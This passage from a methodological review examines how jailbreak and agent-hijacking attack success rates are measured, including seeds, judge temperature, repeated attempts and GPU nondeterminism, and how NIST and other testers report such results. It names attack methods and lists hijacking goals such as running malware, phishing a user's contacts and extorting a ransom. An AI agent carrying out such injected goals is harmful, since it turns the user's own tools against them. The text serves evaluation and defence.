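| Queries | Every response drawn from the target model, including failed calls and retries, and the rule for stopping |
| Tokens | Input and output tokens, separately for the target model and any models that write prompts or judge responses |
| Computation | Processor time on stated hardware, including gradient calculations |
| Money | Total price, with the date and the price of each model |
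| Access | Whether the attacker needs the model's internals, control of its settings, or only the ability to send messages |

He, Wen and colleagues argue that queries to the target should be the main unit for measuring attacks by people who can only send messages. Every such attack needs queries, and researchers can count them exactly, while outsiders can't measure the computation inside a commercial model. Providers also limit queries and may suspend accounts that send many harmful ones. These are good reasons to use queries as the common limit, but the other resources an attack uses still matter. The ReNeLLM method averaged only 3.9 queries per request, the fewest among the methods for which the study calculated an average, but it kept that number low by making many calls to a second model that rewrote the prompts.

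The average number of queries can also mislead if it is reported without the ASR. On Llama 3.1 8B, TAP averaged 16.2 queries per request and Best-of-N 27.4, but Best-of-N succeeded on more requests and needed no second model. Both averages depend on the limit of 100 queries, because each failed request counts as 100 and would count as more under a higher limit.

Of the things an attack requires, access is the hardest to express as a number. GCG needs gradients from the target model or a similar one, while Generation Exploitation needs control of settings such as temperature. Part of Generation Exploitation would have been impossible on GPT-5-nano, which accepted only its default temperature, however many queries the attacker made. Two methods with the same ASR after the same number of attempts may therefore be usable by different attackers.

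## Repeating jailbreak tests with different seeds, temperatures and judges

The attack success rate (ASR) of a jailbreak can change when someone repeats the test, even if every jailbreak gets the same number of attempts. The model may answer differently, the attack may produce a different prompt, or the judge may classify the same answer differently. Two studies measured these effects. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026) repeated plain harmful requests with different seeds and temperatures. *The Great Pretender* (Monteuuis, Chen and Petit, 2026) tested four jailbreaks on five models and judged the results up to ten times.

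### Plain requests with five seeds

Larsen sent 876 harmful requests from two standard collections, AdvBench and HarmBench, to four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. The requests used no jailbreak. Each model answered each request with five seeds at each of four temperatures, for 70,080 responses. Claude 3.5 Haiku, the judge, labelled each response as a refusal, partial help or full compliance. A request "flipped" if its five responses at one temperature didn't all get the same label.

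| Temperature | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Qwen 3 8B | Mean of the four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.1% | 4.9% | 9.2% | 12.0% | 7.8% |
| 0.3 | 12.7% | 9.9% | 15.4% | 17.6% | 13.9% |
| 0.7 | 17.2% | 11.3% | 20.1% | 18.6% | 16.8% |
| 1.0 | 23.6% | 12.6% | 22.8% | 18.4% | 19.4% |

At temperature 0 the seed shouldn't matter, so the five seeds are just five reruns, and 7.8% of requests still flipped.

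A flip rate rises with the number of runs. If a request has a 2% chance of getting an unusual label each time, it will flip in about 10% of sets of five runs but 33% of sets of 20. Larsen's mean rate over all 20 responses, 24.9%, is higher than the rate at any single temperature partly for this reason. That figure also counts changes between refusal and partial help as flips. With only two labels, the rate falls to 17.8% if partial help counts as compliance and 11.4% if it counts as refusal.

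The harm in many of the unstable requests is also debatable. Larsen called a request unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 labels agreed. Of the 112 requests about copyrighted text, 89.3% were unstable, compared with 22% of those about hacking and none of those about self-harm. More flips don't necessarily mean more successful attacks. The models complied least often at temperature 1, perhaps because some answers were incoherent.

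### How many flips came from the judge

Larsen left the Claude judge at its default temperature of 1, so it could label identical text differently. At temperature 0, Llama gave exactly the same response in all five runs for 643 requests, and the judge labelled only one of those inconsistently. Qwen 2.5 gave identical responses for only 154 requests, and the judge labelled nine of those inconsistently.

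The judge alone caused those nine flips, out of 81 for Qwen 2.5 at temperature 0. If it was equally inconsistent on all 876 requests, it would have caused about 51 flips. Nine cases are too few for a reliable extrapolation, but Qwen 2.5's answers may be no less stable than Llama's, even though Qwen 2.5's flip rate is nearly twice as high.

The calculation also shows that differently worded responses to the same request often get the same label. Qwen 2.5's wording varied on 82% of requests at temperature 0, but the label changed on only 9%.

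### How many runs each request needs

Larsen also measured how often one run gives the same label as the majority of five. For Llama, with a larger Llama model as the judge, they agreed 98.7% of the time at temperature 0 and 90.3% at temperature 1. With three runs, agreement rose to 99.7% and 94.8%. Larsen recommends more runs at higher temperatures, which is sensible, but these figures don't establish how many are enough. The smaller samples come from the same five runs that define the majority, so agreement must reach 100% at five runs.

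The majority label can also understate the risk from repeated attempts. A model that complies in two of five runs counts as refusing, but an attacker who can try five times will probably succeed. Across the four models, Larsen found 454 combinations of model and request (13% of the total) where at least one of 20 responses was fully compliant. For the median combination in this group, an attacker would need about two tries.

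### Ten verdicts on one response

Monteuuis and colleagues tested four jailbreaks. Best-of-N tries many variations of a request, PAIR and TAP use a second model to revise the prompt, and Crescendo spreads the attack over several messages. The target models had from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. The judges were the 1-billion and 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama Guard, a model that classifies text as safe or harmful.

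Their main proposal is to ask the judge *k* times and count a success only if all *k* verdicts are "harmful". If *r*ⱼ is 1 when verdict *j* is "harmful" and 0 otherwise, the score for one jailbreak prompt is

*r*₁ × *r*₂ × … × *r*ₖ

A single "safe" verdict makes the product zero. The ASR at *k* is the average of these products over all prompts. This applies the "success every time" rule from the previous section to the judge's verdicts.

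Going from one verdict to ten lowered ASR by 12 to 24 points in all 11 combinations of attack, target and judge. PAIR's ASR, for example, fell from 96% to 80%. Monteuuis and colleagues conclude that testing with one verdict overstates success, and present the fall as evidence that jailbreaks don't work consistently.

The results don't support that explanation. With the judge's temperature at 0, ASR was the same for one verdict and ten in every combination. If the target model had produced a new response for each verdict, some responses would almost certainly have been safer than others, and ASR would still have fallen. The ten verdicts must therefore have been on the same response, so the fall measures how often the judge's verdicts on that response differed, not how often a jailbreak would work if an attacker used it again.

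The fall in ASR also doesn't prove that a single verdict is biased, because under this rule ASR can't rise as *k* increases, even with an excellent judge. Suppose a judge recognises a harmful response 95% of the time, with independent errors. It will recognise the response ten times in a row only 60% of the time, so the all-ten rule would reject 40% of real successes. The rule does remove nearly all random false alarms, because a judge that wrongly calls a response harmful 30% of the time will almost never do so ten times in a row. A majority vote would remove most errors of both kinds.

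Repeated verdicts are more useful when an attack uses the judge to search for a prompt. Best-of-N could try up to 10,000 candidates here and stopped at the first one the judge accepted. A noisy judge may have accepted that candidate only by chance. Monteuuis and colleagues therefore also varied how many "harmful" verdicts in a row a candidate needed during the search. Raising this number from one to ten increased the final ASR, under the all-ten rule, by 12 to 30 points. A stricter search also takes more queries, so a fair comparison would report the number of queries too.

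### What judge temperature does

The judge's temperature had the largest effect in the study. With ten verdicts, Crescendo's ASR fell from 86% at judge temperature 0 to 32% at temperature 1. Across all 11 combinations, ASR fell by 15 to 54 percentage points.

Monteuuis and colleagues write in their introduction that raising the judge's temperature "inflates single-shot ASR by up to 54 percentage points", but their results section gives 54 points as a fall in the ASR based on ten verdicts, not one. A 54-point rise would also have been impossible for Crescendo. Its ASR with one verdict was already 86% at judge temperature 0, so it could have risen by at most 14 points.

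Judge temperature can move a single-verdict ASR in either direction. Suppose a judge chooses between "harmful" and "safe", and at temperature 1 it says "harmful" with the probability in the left column:

| Chance of "harmful" per verdict | Verdict at temperature 0 | Counted as a success by one verdict at temperature 1 | Counted as a success by all ten at temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | Always harmful | 90% | 35% |
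| 60% | Always harmful | 60% | 0.6% |
| 40% | Always safe | 40% | 0.01% |

Raising the temperature lowers the single-verdict ASR for responses like the first two and raises it for responses like the third. The all-ten rule turns even mild inconsistency into a large fall. Crescendo's result would follow if the judge said "harmful" 91% of the time for each response that it had accepted at temperature 0, and never for the others:

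0.86 × 0.906¹⁰ ≈ 32%

With one verdict at temperature 1, the ASR would then be 0.86 × 0.906, or about 78%. So a 54-point fall under the all-ten rule could correspond to a fall of only 8 points under the usual single-verdict rule.

Setting the judge's temperature to 0 is a good default because it removes random variation in its verdicts. It doesn't make the judge more accurate, since a systematic bias remains at any temperature. A response with a 51% chance of a "harmful" verdict when verdicts are sampled gets that verdict every time at temperature 0, so ten identical verdicts provide no more evidence than one.

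### Fifty points between seeds

Monteuuis and colleagues also ran each attack with five seeds. In most combinations, the highest and lowest ASRs across seeds differed by at most 20 points, but for Best-of-N with the larger judge they differed by 50 points under the all-ten rule. The attacks stayed in the same order across seeds, so Monteuuis and colleagues advise that researchers who only want to rank attacks needn't report the seed. For absolute rates, they suggest averaging over at least three seeds.

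The evidence for this advice is weak because they tested only ten prompts, as they mention when discussing the 50-point spread. If an attack succeeds on half of all possible prompts, the standard error of its measured ASR on ten of them is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 10) ≈ 0.158, or about 16 points

A spread of 50 points between the best and worst of five runs isn't surprising at this sample size. If you toss ten coins five times, the highest and lowest head counts will differ by at least five about a quarter of the time. The outcomes of real prompts are usually more predictable than coin tosses, but testing 11 combinations also gave a large spread more chances to appear.

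Rankings are uncertain too. If one attack has a true ASR of 60% and another 50%, and a researcher tests each once on its own ten prompts, the weaker attack will come out ahead about a quarter of the time. Using the same prompts for both attacks usually helps, but those ten may still suit the weaker one. All five seeds would then give the same wrong ranking, so the stable order in this study is weak evidence of the order on other prompts.

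The study is inconsistent about the number of prompts. An appendix calculates confidence intervals from 1,000 prompts and five seeds, or 5,000 runs, which is hard to reconcile with the explicit remark about ten prompts. At an ASR of 50%, 5,000 runs give a margin of about 1.4 points either side. Ten prompts and five seeds give only 50 runs, and the same method then gives a margin of about 13 points. The published rates of 96%, 86%, 80% and 32% are all multiples of 2%, as they would be with 50 runs, though that could easily be a coincidence.

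### Why extra seeds can't replace extra prompts

Let *p*ᵢ be the probability that an attack succeeds on prompt *i* in one run. A researcher draws *n* prompts at random from the population of interest and runs the attack on each one *K* times with independent seeds. The measured attack success rate (ASR) then depends on which prompts were drawn and on the random outcomes of the runs on each prompt.

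Each run on prompt *i* succeeds with probability *p*ᵢ, so its outcome has variance *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ). Averaging over *K* runs per prompt divides this by *K*, and averaging over *n* prompts divides it further by *n*. The runs are therefore expected to contribute E[*p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ)]/(*nK*) to the variance of the overall average, where E means the average over all possible prompts.

The choice of prompts adds to this. Even with unlimited runs, the researcher would only learn the average *p*ᵢ of these *n* prompts, which differs from the average for all prompts. The variance of that difference is Var(*p*ᵢ)/*n*. Adding the two parts gives

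variance of measured ASR = Var(*p*ᵢ)/*n* + E[*p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ)]/(*nK*)

Because *K* appears only in the last term, more seeds reduce only the noise from the runs, while more prompts also reduce the error from the choice of prompts.

For example, suppose success chances are spread evenly from 0 to 100%. Then Var(*p*ᵢ) is 1/12 and E[*p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ)] is 1/6, which gives these standard errors:

| Prompts | Seeds per prompt | Total runs | Standard error |
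|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 15.8 points |
| 10 | 5 | 50 | 10.8 points |
| 50 | 1 | 50 | 7.1 points |
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 9.2 points |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 1.6 points |

Fifty prompts with one seed each give a better estimate than ten prompts with 100 seeds each, and need a twentieth of the runs. New prompts can take more work than new seeds, though, if someone has to write and check them.

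With one run per prompt, the two terms always add up to *m*(1 − *m*)/*n*, where *m* is the true average ASR, so the 16-point calculation didn't depend on how the success chances were spread. Setting the model's temperature to 0 makes nearly every *p*ᵢ either 0 or 1. This moves the uncertainty from the second term to the first, so a single-run ASR doesn't become much more precise.

Larsen's results look less alarming with this formula, because a model can be very inconsistent on individual requests while its overall score hardly changes. At temperature 1, 19.4% of requests flipped. Even if all of those had split three to two, the noise from a single run per request would add only about 0.8 points to the standard error of an average over 876 requests.

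The formula assumes that runs are independent and that no seed affects many prompts at once. If an attack uses one seed to build a single prompt template for every request, an unlucky seed lowers all the results together. Only more seeds reduce that error, so the researcher needs several templates as well as many requests. Repeated runs are also the only way to learn how an individual request's results vary, and they are the right method for studying how a model responds to one fixed list of requests. RobustBench's four-seed check, where the deviations were tiny, was that kind of test on one fixed set of images.

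### Choosing the best seed

Researchers who run several seeds and report only the highest ASR will overstate the attack's success. Suppose an attack has a 50% chance of succeeding on each of ten prompts in each run. The average of five runs will be close to 50%, but the highest of the five will average 68%. A developer who reports the lowest of the five would get 32% on average for the same attack, making a defence look much better than it is.

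Reporting an attack's best seed overstates its success more as the number of seeds grows, because the maximum keeps rising while the average settles. It also makes comparisons unfair, since an attack reported at its best seed would seem 18 points better than an identical attack reported at its mean.

If an attacker could run five searches and keep the best prompt, the researcher should count all five searches as part of the attack. The researcher should then select the best prompt and measure it again with fresh runs on new requests, because the score used to select it partly reflects luck.

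### Why temperature 0 doesn't guarantee the same answer

A seed fixes the random draws used to choose tokens, but the token probabilities can still vary between runs. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that repeating the arithmetic behind them requires changes to the software and the server. Monteuuis and colleagues ran 20 ordinary prompts ten times at temperature 0 on a commercial service. Responses matched exactly 98.5% of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5 but only 58.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

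Batching is a major cause of the variation, because the batch size affects the order in which the server adds numbers. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a sum of four numbers. When a request is alone in a batch, two processing units might calculate *a* + *b* and *c* + *d* separately and then add the results. In a larger batch, one unit might add all four in order. Parallel processing alone doesn't explain the variation, because Thinking Machines Lab multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a graphics processor and got identical results.

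The resulting rounding differences matter when two tokens are nearly tied. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, measured the gap between the two most likely tokens at 2.6 million positions. At about 1% of these positions, the most likely token was at most about 1.1 times as likely as the second. With ordinary 16-bit numbers, changing the type of processor typically altered this ratio by about 6%, enough to reverse some of the close cases. If each token has a 0.3% chance of changing, a 300-token answer has about a 59% chance of containing at least one change, after which the model is continuing a different text.

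Cooper and colleagues ran three models on three types of Nvidia processor with the same software at temperature 0. The output differed between at least two of the processors for 31% to 100% of problems, depending on the model and the test. Even on one processor, up to 25% of pairs of runs differed, because the batches differed. The problems were mathematics and science questions, so the rates for refusals may be lower, especially if the refusals are short.

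The effects can change the final score. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compared 12 combinations of processor type, number of processors and batch size. According to Cooper and colleagues' summary, accuracy on one mathematics test varied by up to 9% and answer length by up to 9,000 tokens.

Differences between runs can also come from the prompt rather than from arithmetic. The standard prompt template for Llama 3.2 inserts the current date, so a test that runs past midnight sends the model different text. Cooper and colleagues found that the date change alone produced differences on up to 37.6% of problems, which they could have mistaken for a hardware effect. They fixed the date for all their reported experiments. Saving the complete text sent to the model would expose this kind of problem.

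Outside researchers have even less control over hosted models. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) reports that, over thousands of completions with fixed seeds, OpenAI's service occasionally gave different tokens. It also notes that the same open model performs differently at different hosting companies, which may use different templates, software or number formats. A provider can change any of these without renaming the model. Comparing saved outputs can help detect such changes, and *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) cites work that uses this method to catch a switch to a cheaper or less precise version. But one changed answer isn't enough evidence, because ordinary batching could have caused it.

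*Beyond Reproducibility* points out that rounding also affects runs above temperature 0, because it changes the token probabilities. Suppose the software draws a number between 0 and 1 and picks "yes" if the number is below the probability of "yes". If two runs with the same seed both draw 0.4003, but rounding makes the probability 0.4001 in the first and 0.4005 in the second, the first run picks "no" and the second picks "yes".

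For the same reason, using the same seed for two attacks doesn't remove chance from the comparison. Their prompts produce different token probabilities from the start, so the same random draws lead to unrelated tokens.

### The cost of repeatable answers

Software can remove the effect of batching by always adding numbers in the same order, but this prevents the server from using its fastest method for each batch. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a mode that does this in SGLang, a program that runs language models. In 50 trials, the ordinary mode gave as many as 18 different outputs for one prompt, while the repeatable mode always gave one. The repeatable mode also accepts a seed for each request, so a run can be repeatable above temperature 0.

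The reported costs use different units, which makes them easy to misread. A job that takes 61.5% longer has a throughput only 38% lower. These figures put them all in terms of time:

| Method | Reported result | Time compared with ordinary running (calculated) |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines Lab's version | 61.5% slower | 1.6 times |
| SGLang's repeatable mode, with an 8-billion-parameter model | 34.35% slower on average | 1.3 times |
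| vLLM's repeatable mode, with much larger models | Up to 74% lower throughput | Up to 3.8 times |
| CoRun, one step of writing output | 32.6 ms instead of 19.4 ms | 1.7 times |

For the same step, vLLM's repeatable mode took 88.4 ms. CoRun is faster because it processes each prompt separately and then pads every batch to a fixed size with dummy entries, which lets it keep the usual fast calculations. This works well for large test runs, where most places in the batch hold real requests. With one active request, CoRun was slower than vLLM's repeatable mode when the fixed size exceeded 64.

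*LLM-42* (2026) does the extra computation only for requests that need repeatable answers. The server first generates tokens the usual, fast way, then checks them with a repeatable calculation and rolls back if they don't match. A company could therefore run a repeatable safety test without slowing its other customers' requests as much.

These methods don't cover every change. Zhao, Yang and colleagues promise identical output only if the hardware, software versions, number format and division of work between processors stay the same. Their direct check used only 32 prompts per model and at most eight tokens of output for each, but they also give a mathematical argument that covers longer answers.

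Cooper and colleagues went further by fixing the order of the main calculations on all three types of processor and using more precise arithmetic. Only one model on one test still differed between processors, on a single problem (0.08%). Their method was 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast as LayerCast, an earlier high-precision method that left differences on up to 0.51% of problems. They haven't tested it on processors from other manufacturers.

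Repeatable answers help with finding bugs and checking published results, but they are a poor use of compute if the aim is to estimate ASR more precisely. With 74% lower throughput, the same machine time covers about a quarter as many prompts, which nearly doubles the standard error.

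## How developers and government testers report attack results

Government testers and AI developers can test models that outside researchers can't access, including models that aren't public yet. Few outsiders can repeat these tests, so readers depend heavily on what the testers choose to publish. US government tests of agent hijacking (indirect prompt injection against an agent) show how much the choice of attack and the number of attempts can change a result.

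### The US tests of agent hijacking

NIST's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first released in January 2025, describes tests by the agency's US AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The institute tested agents running on Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet from October 2024, which had been among the best models at resisting AgentDojo's attacks. The model is old now, so the percentages are mainly useful as a lesson in method.

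The centre's staff spent several days fixing bugs in AgentDojo and adding more serious attack goals. One goal is to make the agent download and run a program from an untrusted address, and another is to make it send a personalised phishing email to everyone the user is due to meet. They often got the agent to carry out the new goals.

They then worked with the UK AI Security Institute to develop attacks against this particular model. They developed the attacks on a random subset of the user tasks in AgentDojo's Workspace suite and measured the results on the remaining tasks. The strongest existing attack had an attack success rate (ASR) of 11%, and the strongest new one had a rate of 81%.

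The new attacks also worked in AgentDojo's other three suites, which have different tools and attack goals, so an attacker may not need to know much about the workplace where the agent operates.

NIST doesn't give the number of held-out tasks, but sampling error is very unlikely to explain a jump of this size. Even with only 20 runs per attack, two successes would be compatible with a true ASR of about 3% to 30%, and 16 successes with about 58% to 92%.

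It's harder to tell whether the upgrade made the model safer. NIST reports that the upgraded model resisted the older attacks much better than its predecessor, but gives no result for the predecessor under the new attacks. Running the new attacks on both models wouldn't settle the question, because the testers designed them for the upgraded one. A fair comparison would need a separate search for attacks on each model, with about the same effort. NIST doesn't say how many hours or candidate attacks its search took, so another team couldn't match that effort.

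### Twenty-five attempts at five goals

For the next test, the centre chose five attack goals and tried each attack 25 times. The average ASR rose from 57% to 80%. NIST doesn't state the counting rule, but presumably an attack counted as a success in the 80% figure if any of its 25 attempts worked. Under that rule the average could hardly have fallen, so only the size of the increase is informative.

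On that reading, the attack never worked in about a fifth of the cases. It might still succeed in those cases with more attempts, because an attack with an 11% chance of success per attempt would fail 25 times in a row about 5% of the time. NIST limits its advice on repeated attempts to applications where an attacker can easily try again. That probably includes an email assistant, since anyone can send it another email.

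The five goals differ enormously in how much harm they would do:

- sending a harmless email to a stranger
- downloading and running a malicious program
- sending a stranger a two-factor authentication code
- sending phishing emails to everyone the user is meeting that day
- stealing the user's five largest files, deleting the originals and demanding a ransom

An average attack success rate (ASR) gives all five attack goals the same weight. Suppose one agent sends the harmless email in 95% of runs and carries out the ransom plan in 20%, while another has these two rates swapped and the same rates for the other goals. Both have the same average ASR, but the second is more dangerous. NIST found that the malicious program attack succeeded often and was serious. The theft of files succeeded less often, but NIST warns against dismissing it for that reason. Reporting the ASR for each goal takes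 no extra runs and lets readers apply their own weights.

### Not reported or not measured

A missing figure can mean that the testers never measured something or that they measured it and left it out. These call for different remedies, because the first needs a new experiment and the second may need only a look at the logs. NIST's written account of the two tests contains the following:

| | New attacks on Workspace | Repeated attempts |
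|---|---|---|
| Model | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October 2024 | The same model |
| ASR | 11% for the strongest old attack, 81% for the strongest new one | 57% at first, 80% after repeated attempts |
| Attempts per case | Apparently one | 25 |
| Attack goals | Number not reported | Five |
| User tasks | Held-out subset, number not reported | Not reported |
| Attacks designed for this model | Yes | Not reported |
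| Results with an added defence | Apparently not measured | Apparently not measured |
| Benign utility | Not reported | Not reported |
| Uncertainty | Not reported | Not reported |
| Latency | Not reported | Not reported |

"Apparently not measured" is an inference from NIST's remark that testing defences against new attacks is an important area for future work. The centre could, however, have measured benign utility with very little work, because AgentDojo automatically checks whether the agent completed the user's task.

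The missing clean results don't weaken the finding that new attacks were far more successful. But clean results would matter to someone choosing between models, because an agent that rarely completes any task might also rarely complete the attacker's task.

The centre published its changes to the benchmark as *AgentDojo-Inspect*, so other researchers can inspect the bug fixes and run the new attack goals. This is a good way to disclose a test. But NIST describes the release as improvements to the framework and doesn't say that it includes the attacks behind the 81%, so researchers could repeat much of the test and still be unable to reproduce its main result.

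### Results from attack competitions

The centre has also studied attacks developed by the public. NIST's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a joint project with Gray Swan, the UK AI Security Institute and several AI developers. Red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses, and a competition lets many people with different ideas attack the same models.

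A competition's success rate usually counts failed drafts as well as finished attacks. If a contestant fails 49 times and then finds a prompt that works, the recorded success rate is 2%, although the finished prompt might work on 80% of new tasks. The rates of 0.5% to 8.5% per attempt in the Gray Swan competition described earlier therefore reflect how hard it was to find successful attacks. They can't be compared directly with NIST's 81%, which measures how well one attack worked after the testers had found it.

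### What NIST's draft guidance asks for

NIST has also drafted NIST AI 800-2, general guidance on testing language models and agents. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the agency released the initial public draft on 30 January 2026 and took comments until 31 March. No final version appears to have followed. The guidance is voluntary and is mainly for technical staff who evaluate AI systems at developers, companies that use the systems or outside testing organisations.

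The last part of the draft covers analysis and reporting. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), written by researchers there who study the reliability of agents, goes through its three practices:

- Practice 3.1 covers statistical analysis and uncertainty. It separates the variation in a model's answers from the variation caused by the choice of test items, as the variance formula in the previous section does. It also warns that other factors, such as the format of the prompt, may affect the result without appearing in the statistical analysis.
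- Practice 3.2 covers sharing details and data. It asks evaluators to "consider reporting both aggregate statistics and item-level results", and it describes the release of transcripts as an emerging practice.
- Practice 3.3 asks evaluators to qualify their claims.

Item-level results are particularly useful for attack tests. A reader with a table of every user task, attack goal, attempt and verdict could calculate all three success rates described in the section on jailbreaks, and see whether a few tasks accounted for most of the successes.

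The Princeton researchers generally support the draft but want more emphasis on repeated runs, which they consider essential. The draft treats the number of trials per item mainly as a trade-off between expense and uncertainty. In their own study, the researchers ran each task five times, covering 14 models and over 500 benchmark runs. Like the critics of single-draw tests of image purifiers, they argue that an average doesn't show how failures are distributed.

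Adding prompts usually improves an estimate of the average attack success rate (ASR) more than repeating runs does, but only repeated runs show what a persistent attacker could achieve. The draft could ask evaluators to choose the number of runs to match the attacker they have in mind.

Princeton University researchers also recommend reporting the worst outcomes and how severe the failures were, because an average counts a badly formatted answer and a deleted database as equal failures. The five hijacking goals above illustrate this. The draft already includes the general point that "high-stakes risk assessments may focus on best- or worst-case behavior".

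### Guidance that leaves out attacks

AI 800-2 focuses on measuring model capabilities, but states that many of its practices also apply to robustness. The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), from the AAIMES Network, an international group of government AI testers, explicitly excludes safeguard testing and red teaming, even when automated. It also excludes tests of agents, because they raise extra questions about the agent's reliability, the software around the model and the isolated environment it runs in.

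NIST expects to cover more kinds of evaluation over time. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced a separate draft, SP 2400-801, on 24 November, with comments open until 22 February. "SI" stands for super intelligence, and uplift is the improvement in what people can do when an AI system helps them. Measuring uplift helps evaluators judge how much harm a successful jailbreak could do, but not how often jailbreaks succeed.

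NIST has also published a report, AI 800-3, on using generalised linear mixed models to estimate the uncertainty of benchmark scores. These models account for some questions being harder than others, and NIST tried them on results from 22 language models on three common benchmarks. The same approach could account for some attack goals being harder than others. But a confidence interval for an average applies to future cases only if they resemble the tested ones, and an attacker will deliberately look for cases that don't. An interval of 8% to 14% around an ASR of 11% would have been correct for the old attacks on Workspace, but it would not have predicted the new attack's success rate.

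Intervals are still worth reporting. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry department (ISED), proposes that almost all evaluations should include them. Its example is a model that gets 83 out of 100 questions right, with a 95% confidence interval from 74% to 89%. A second model that scores 87 may be no better. Intervals are just as important when no attack succeeds, because zero successes in 100 independent attempts is compatible with a true ASR of up to about 3%.

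### Models with their safeguards removed

The models that developers give government testers may not be the versions that customers use. Edwards (2026), in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*, reports that CAISI, the US centre, had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, including some of unreleased models. It had just signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test models before and after release. Developers often give the centre models with reduced safeguards, or none, so that it can measure capabilities relevant to national security.

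Testing a model without its safeguards is a sensible way to find out what it could do if misused, because testers who had to get past the safeguards first might mistake a good filter for a lack of dangerous knowledge. But the result is an undefended baseline, not the attack success rate of the product the developer sells.

Leaving out the baseline is just as misleading, because a low attack success rate (ASR) for the protected product may only mean that the attacks were weak. The developer can easily test both the protected and unprotected versions, but an outsider usually has access only to the protected one.

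The developer may change the model or its filters after pre-release testing, so the report should identify the exact version tested and the safeguards that were active. If either changes before release, the developer should repeat at least part of the test on the final product, including the clean tasks, because a late filter adjustment could make the product refuse more ordinary requests.

### Who did the testing

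ISED also asks evaluators to disclose their relationship with the developer. A developer that tests its own model has an interest in a low ASR, and it can choose which attacks to try, when to stop searching and which results to publish. A security company that sells defences may benefit from a high ASR.

Government testers have interests too. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page, the centre is the industry's main point of contact for testing within the US government, and its agreements with developers are voluntary. Its duties include evaluating both American and "adversary" systems, guarding against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology and helping to secure US dominance of international standards. This is a good reason to publish the same details for American and foreign models, and to give each the same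 attempt budget and a comparable search for attacks, though it does not show that the centre's results are biased.

### Reasons for withholding details

Testers have good reasons not to publish everything. ISED recommends openness by default but makes exceptions for three kinds of material:

| Material | Why testers might withhold it | What ISED suggests or allows |
|---|---|---|
| Test questions about weapons or cyberattacks | The questions and answers could themselves be dangerous | Describe how the set was made and validated, possibly with synthetic examples |
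| Successful attack methods | Readers could use them against the tested model | Give a general description in public and send the details securely to trusted parties |
| Test sets in general | Developers may train later models on them, which makes future scores meaningless | Keep back a large part of the set |

The last reason applies to attacks as well as to ordinary questions. A model trained on a published set of attacks could score well on that set and remain vulnerable to other attacks. Testers can check for this by publishing a random part of their attacks and keeping the rest private. If a later model resists the public attacks much better than the private ones, it has probably learned the public set. The split has to be random because otherwise the private attacks might be harder.

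Test sets are hard to keep private when the developer hosts the model, because the developer's servers receive every prompt. A tester may need an agreement that the developer won't store the prompts or train on them.

Developers also have commercial reasons for secrecy. They may not want to reveal an unreleased model, the workings of a filter or their customers' conversations, although a sample of real conversations is the best evidence of how often a safeguard blocks harmless requests. Technical methods may eventually reduce this conflict. Edwards reports that the US centre began working with the nonprofit OpenMined in March 2026 on ways to evaluate AI systems while keeping data confidential.

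Secrecy about a filter also makes it harder for independent teams to design adaptive attacks. A developer could give the details to a few trusted testers, which would allow a proper test without making the details public. The developer should then state how much the testers knew.

### What outsiders can still check

Developers and testers can withhold an attack and still report the numbers related to it. An attacker would gain almost nothing from learning how many held-out tasks NIST used or how many clean tasks the agent completed. The same usually applies to the number of attempts, the stopping rule, the judge's error rates and the time a safeguard adds. Anyone who withholds these details for safety reasons would need to explain how they could help an attacker.

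Transcripts are harder to publish, because the transcript of a successful attack contains the attack. A tester could remove private information from the transcripts of clean runs and publish them. For each attacked run, the tester could instead publish a row containing a code for the task and goal, the attempt number and the verdict. Readers could then recalculate the rates and their uncertainty, but they would have to trust the verdicts.

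An outside evaluator with confidential access can remove much of that need for trust. ISED distinguishes what the public should see from what governments, oversight bodies and the developer should receive. With the full records, a trusted evaluator could compare the published counts with the logs, ask people to relabel a random sample of responses, and rerun some attacks on the released product. The evaluator should also try new attacks, because checking the old results can only confirm that the developer reported its own test accurately.

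The developer can make such a check more convincing by publishing a cryptographic hash of the withheld test set, a short code calculated from the file, before the evaluator arrives. Any later change to the file would produce a different code, so the evaluator could confirm that the developer hadn't since swapped or removed test cases. The hash of a large file reveals nothing useful about the attacks inside it. The evaluator still has to judge whether those attacks were any good.

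ISED expects evaluators to use standard templates more, such as one from the US centre, but warns that rigid rules could encourage developers to optimise for what the form requires. For example, if developers only had to report whether they had used adaptive attacks, they could answer yes after an afternoon's work. Templates for attack tests should therefore also require them to report who designed the attacks, what the designers knew about the safeguards and how long they searched.

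## What a complete report contains

The eight cases went wrong, or avoided going wrong, in different parts of the experiment:

| Case | What researchers omitted, mixed or separated | Effect on the result | Did the ranking change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSec | Averaged over attacks and reused images made against an undefended classifier | Defences looked stronger | Yes. NAT came out ahead of the stronger Madry defence |
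| DiffPure | Attacked with inaccurate gradients | The defence looked stronger, at 70.64% instead of the mid-forties | Yes. It lost its lead over adversarial training |
| Firewalls on AgentDojo | Separated clean and attacked runs, which a single score would pool | Pooling favours the defence that does better on the commoner kind of run | Yes, between attack shares of 10% and 90.7% |
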